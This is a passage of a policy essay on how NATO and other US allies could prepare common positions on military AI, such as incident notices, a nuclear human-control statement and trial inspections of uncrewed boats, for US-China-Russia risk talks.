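Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, argues in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* that talks on nuclear risk are more achievable than cuts in weapons, and could cover crisis communication, doctrine and the dangers of new technologies. If she is right, AI could soon come up in a forum that includes Russia. At Reykjavik in 1986, the allies were most alarmed by surprises on subjects where they had no common position with Washington. They could avoid some surprises this time by preparing a common position on military AI before the dialogue is scheduled.

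### What the allies could usefully prepare

Definitions would be a sensible place to start, because the allies disagree among themselves. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, considers two allies that operate the same targeting system but have different national rules on when it may kill without a human decision. NATO has made their machines work together without settling whose rule applies. Oktenli proposes that each country declare its threshold, in a form the software can read, before it joins a shared system.

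Those declarations would also show whether the allies have a common position to take to other governments. Officials could give every allied government the same dozen cases and ask which ones need a person's approval. The cases might include an air defence battery in automatic mode and a drone that returns fire. If 28 governments gave the same answer on a case, Washington could offer that answer to Beijing as a reading of "major military action" that its allies could accept. If the governments split evenly, American negotiators would know not to raise that case.

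A common nuclear statement should be easier. Britain, France and the United States could reissue their 2022 promise of human control over nuclear weapons, and the other allies could endorse it. Endorsement would mean most from the countries that host American nuclear bombs, since their pilots might have to deliver them. Russia complains about this arrangement and could ask whether the promise covers it. The United States could then offer Russia and China the same text in the nuclear dialogue, so that each would know what the other had been promised. France does not take part in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, so the three governments would do better to draft the text themselves and then bring it to the Council.

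NATO is probably best suited to drafting an incident notice, because its members' ships and aircraft already exchange standard messages that officers from any member country can fill in and read. A case from the spring of 2026 shows why the draft needs care. An American analyst used a chatbot to help write an intelligence report, which wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and troops were ready to board when a closer review found the mistake. CNN first reported the case, and *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) retold it in a Chinese state newspaper, which had an interest in publicising an American mistake.

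No weapon malfunctioned in that case and no system disobeyed an order, so a notice limited to AI acting outside its instructions would not have covered it. Yet one of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". A better draft would include false information from AI that has caused forces to move. Allied officers could then rehearse the case and find out whether anyone would send the notice. Washington had caught its mistake in time, and sending a notice would have revealed to Beijing how close American troops had come to boarding its ship.

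The allies also have a stake in the wording, because British and French warships sail in Asian waters too and the channel that Trump and Xi endorsed is bilateral. If a British drone hit a Chinese ship, the British government would need to know whether to report it through Washington or find its own channel to Beijing.

Trial inspections would take longer, but participants could learn the most from them. Britain and Norway began similar trials in 2007 to find out whether inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning its design. In one exercise Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power, and the British played the inspectors.

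Allied navies could try this with uncrewed boats. One team would secretly alter the software on 20 of 40 boats, and inspectors from another country would look for the changes. If they found 14 of the 20, their detection rate would be 70%, but with so few boats the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. In the earlier illustration of cheating, the required rate was one-third if inspection exposed no secrets and one-half if it exposed some. The inspectors would therefore meet the one-third requirement, but might not meet the one-half requirement. If they found 70 of 100 altered boats, the range would narrow to roughly 60% to 79%, which is above both required rates.

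The inspectors could also write down everything they had learned about how the boats fight, which would show the allies how much secret information an inspection exposes. The result would make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the allied engineers trying to cheat would have only a few weeks and a modest budget, while a government might have years.

### Moscow, Beijing and the missing Asian allies

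NATO's relations with Russia are very poor. The NATO-Russia Council, which the two sides created in 2002 for consultation, has apparently not met since January 2022, six weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia had already closed its mission to NATO in 2021, after the alliance expelled eight of the mission's members as suspected spies. The Ankara declaration calls Russia a "long-term threat".

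NATO can still prepare talks in which it takes no part. In the 1980s the alliance existed because of the Soviet Union, yet Moscow negotiated with Washington knowing that American diplomats consulted their allies at every stage. But today a proposal with NATO's name on it would give Moscow an easy excuse to refuse. Washington could present the text as its own, but 32 governments would have seen it, and someone might leak the fallback position along with the opening one.

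China has its own reasons for hostility to NATO. NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people, and Chinese officials still bring it up. In February 2022 Xi joined Putin in opposing NATO's enlargement. Beijing objects most to the alliance's interest in Asia, and would see a NATO position on how Chinese and American boats should behave near Taiwan as an example of it. NATO and Chinese officials have stayed in contact at a low level, but Beijing wouldn't use those contacts to seek an agreement with Washington when Xi can deal with Trump directly, having met him three times in about six months.

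NATO's geographic limits are a stronger objection than how either rival feels. The North Atlantic Treaty's promise of mutual defence covers Europe, North America and the Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, but not Guam or Hawaii. An accident between American and Chinese boats would most likely happen in waters where Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines have far more at stake than European allies such as Portugal. NATO invites some of these countries to its meetings as partners, but they have no say over its texts. Asian allies already fear being divided from Washington, as Kühn and Williams warned, and would hardly be reassured if it consulted only Europe.

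Agreement among 32 governments also takes time, and European members have to keep their work in NATO compatible with what they do in the European Union. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* notes that NATO puts most weight on armed forces working together, while the EU stresses sovereignty and industry. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how long it lasts and how much it helps. Suppose an agreement would be useful until a fixed date *N* months away. Talks that start now have a chance *p* of success, and talks that start after *T* months of consultation have a chance *q*. Waiting is better when

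*q*(*N* − *T*) > *pN*.

If the agreement would be useful for four years and the chance of reaching it now is 30%, a year of consultation is worth the delay only if it raises that chance above 40%. For three months of consultation, the threshold is 32%. A quick round on the wording of a notice would therefore be easy to justify, but it would be very hard to justify preparing a whole allied position, as NATO did over almost three years for the talks on conventional forces. Washington could avoid most of the delay by consulting its allies while it went on talking to Beijing.

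### Smaller groups, summits and direct talks

Washington has other ways to bring allies in, and some suit particular tasks better than NATO does.

| Where to prepare | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | Incident notices, definitions, trial inspections | No Asian members, and any ally can block a text |
| United States, Britain and France | A statement on nuclear decisions | Little to contribute on rules near China's coast |
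| A few allies from Europe and Asia | Trials of uncrewed boats and aircraft | Beijing may see a bloc forming against it |
| REAIM summits | Broad principles for many countries | Neither Washington nor Beijing endorsed the last text |
| Direct talks with China or Russia | Channels and rules for encounters | Allies may learn the terms afterwards |

Smaller groups have a better recent record than NATO as a whole. Three governments wrote the nuclear promise, and in April 2023 the United States, Britain and Australia flew a swarm of AI-enabled drones together in England under their AUKUS partnership. The AUKUS governments could run the first trial inspection without asking the other 30 NATO members, and the trial would include a Pacific ally, Australia. China has denounced AUKUS since its creation in 2021, so Beijing would not welcome the results as a neutral standard. The trial would not need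 Beijing's approval, however, if its purpose were to teach American negotiators what inspection can find. European governments are also turning to smaller groups, though Chatham House describes these partly as ways to act without the United States.

The REAIM summits once looked more promising than NATO as a way to bring China into talks, since China endorsed the first summit's text in 2023. They never offered a way to bring in Russia, which the organisers did not invite that year. After the A Coruña summit, they remain useful for countries that want to agree principles among themselves, but the two governments with the most advanced military AI have stepped away.

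Direct talks have produced nearly every result so far, including the Lima sentence and the promised channel. They can begin whenever two leaders want them to, and they suit Chinese officials, who prefer to deal with Washington alone. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. That is a reason not to delay the channel while others draft proposals for it. But the channel still lacks a published definition of an incident. Allied officers could write one in a few weeks, and Bessent's team could choose whether to use it.
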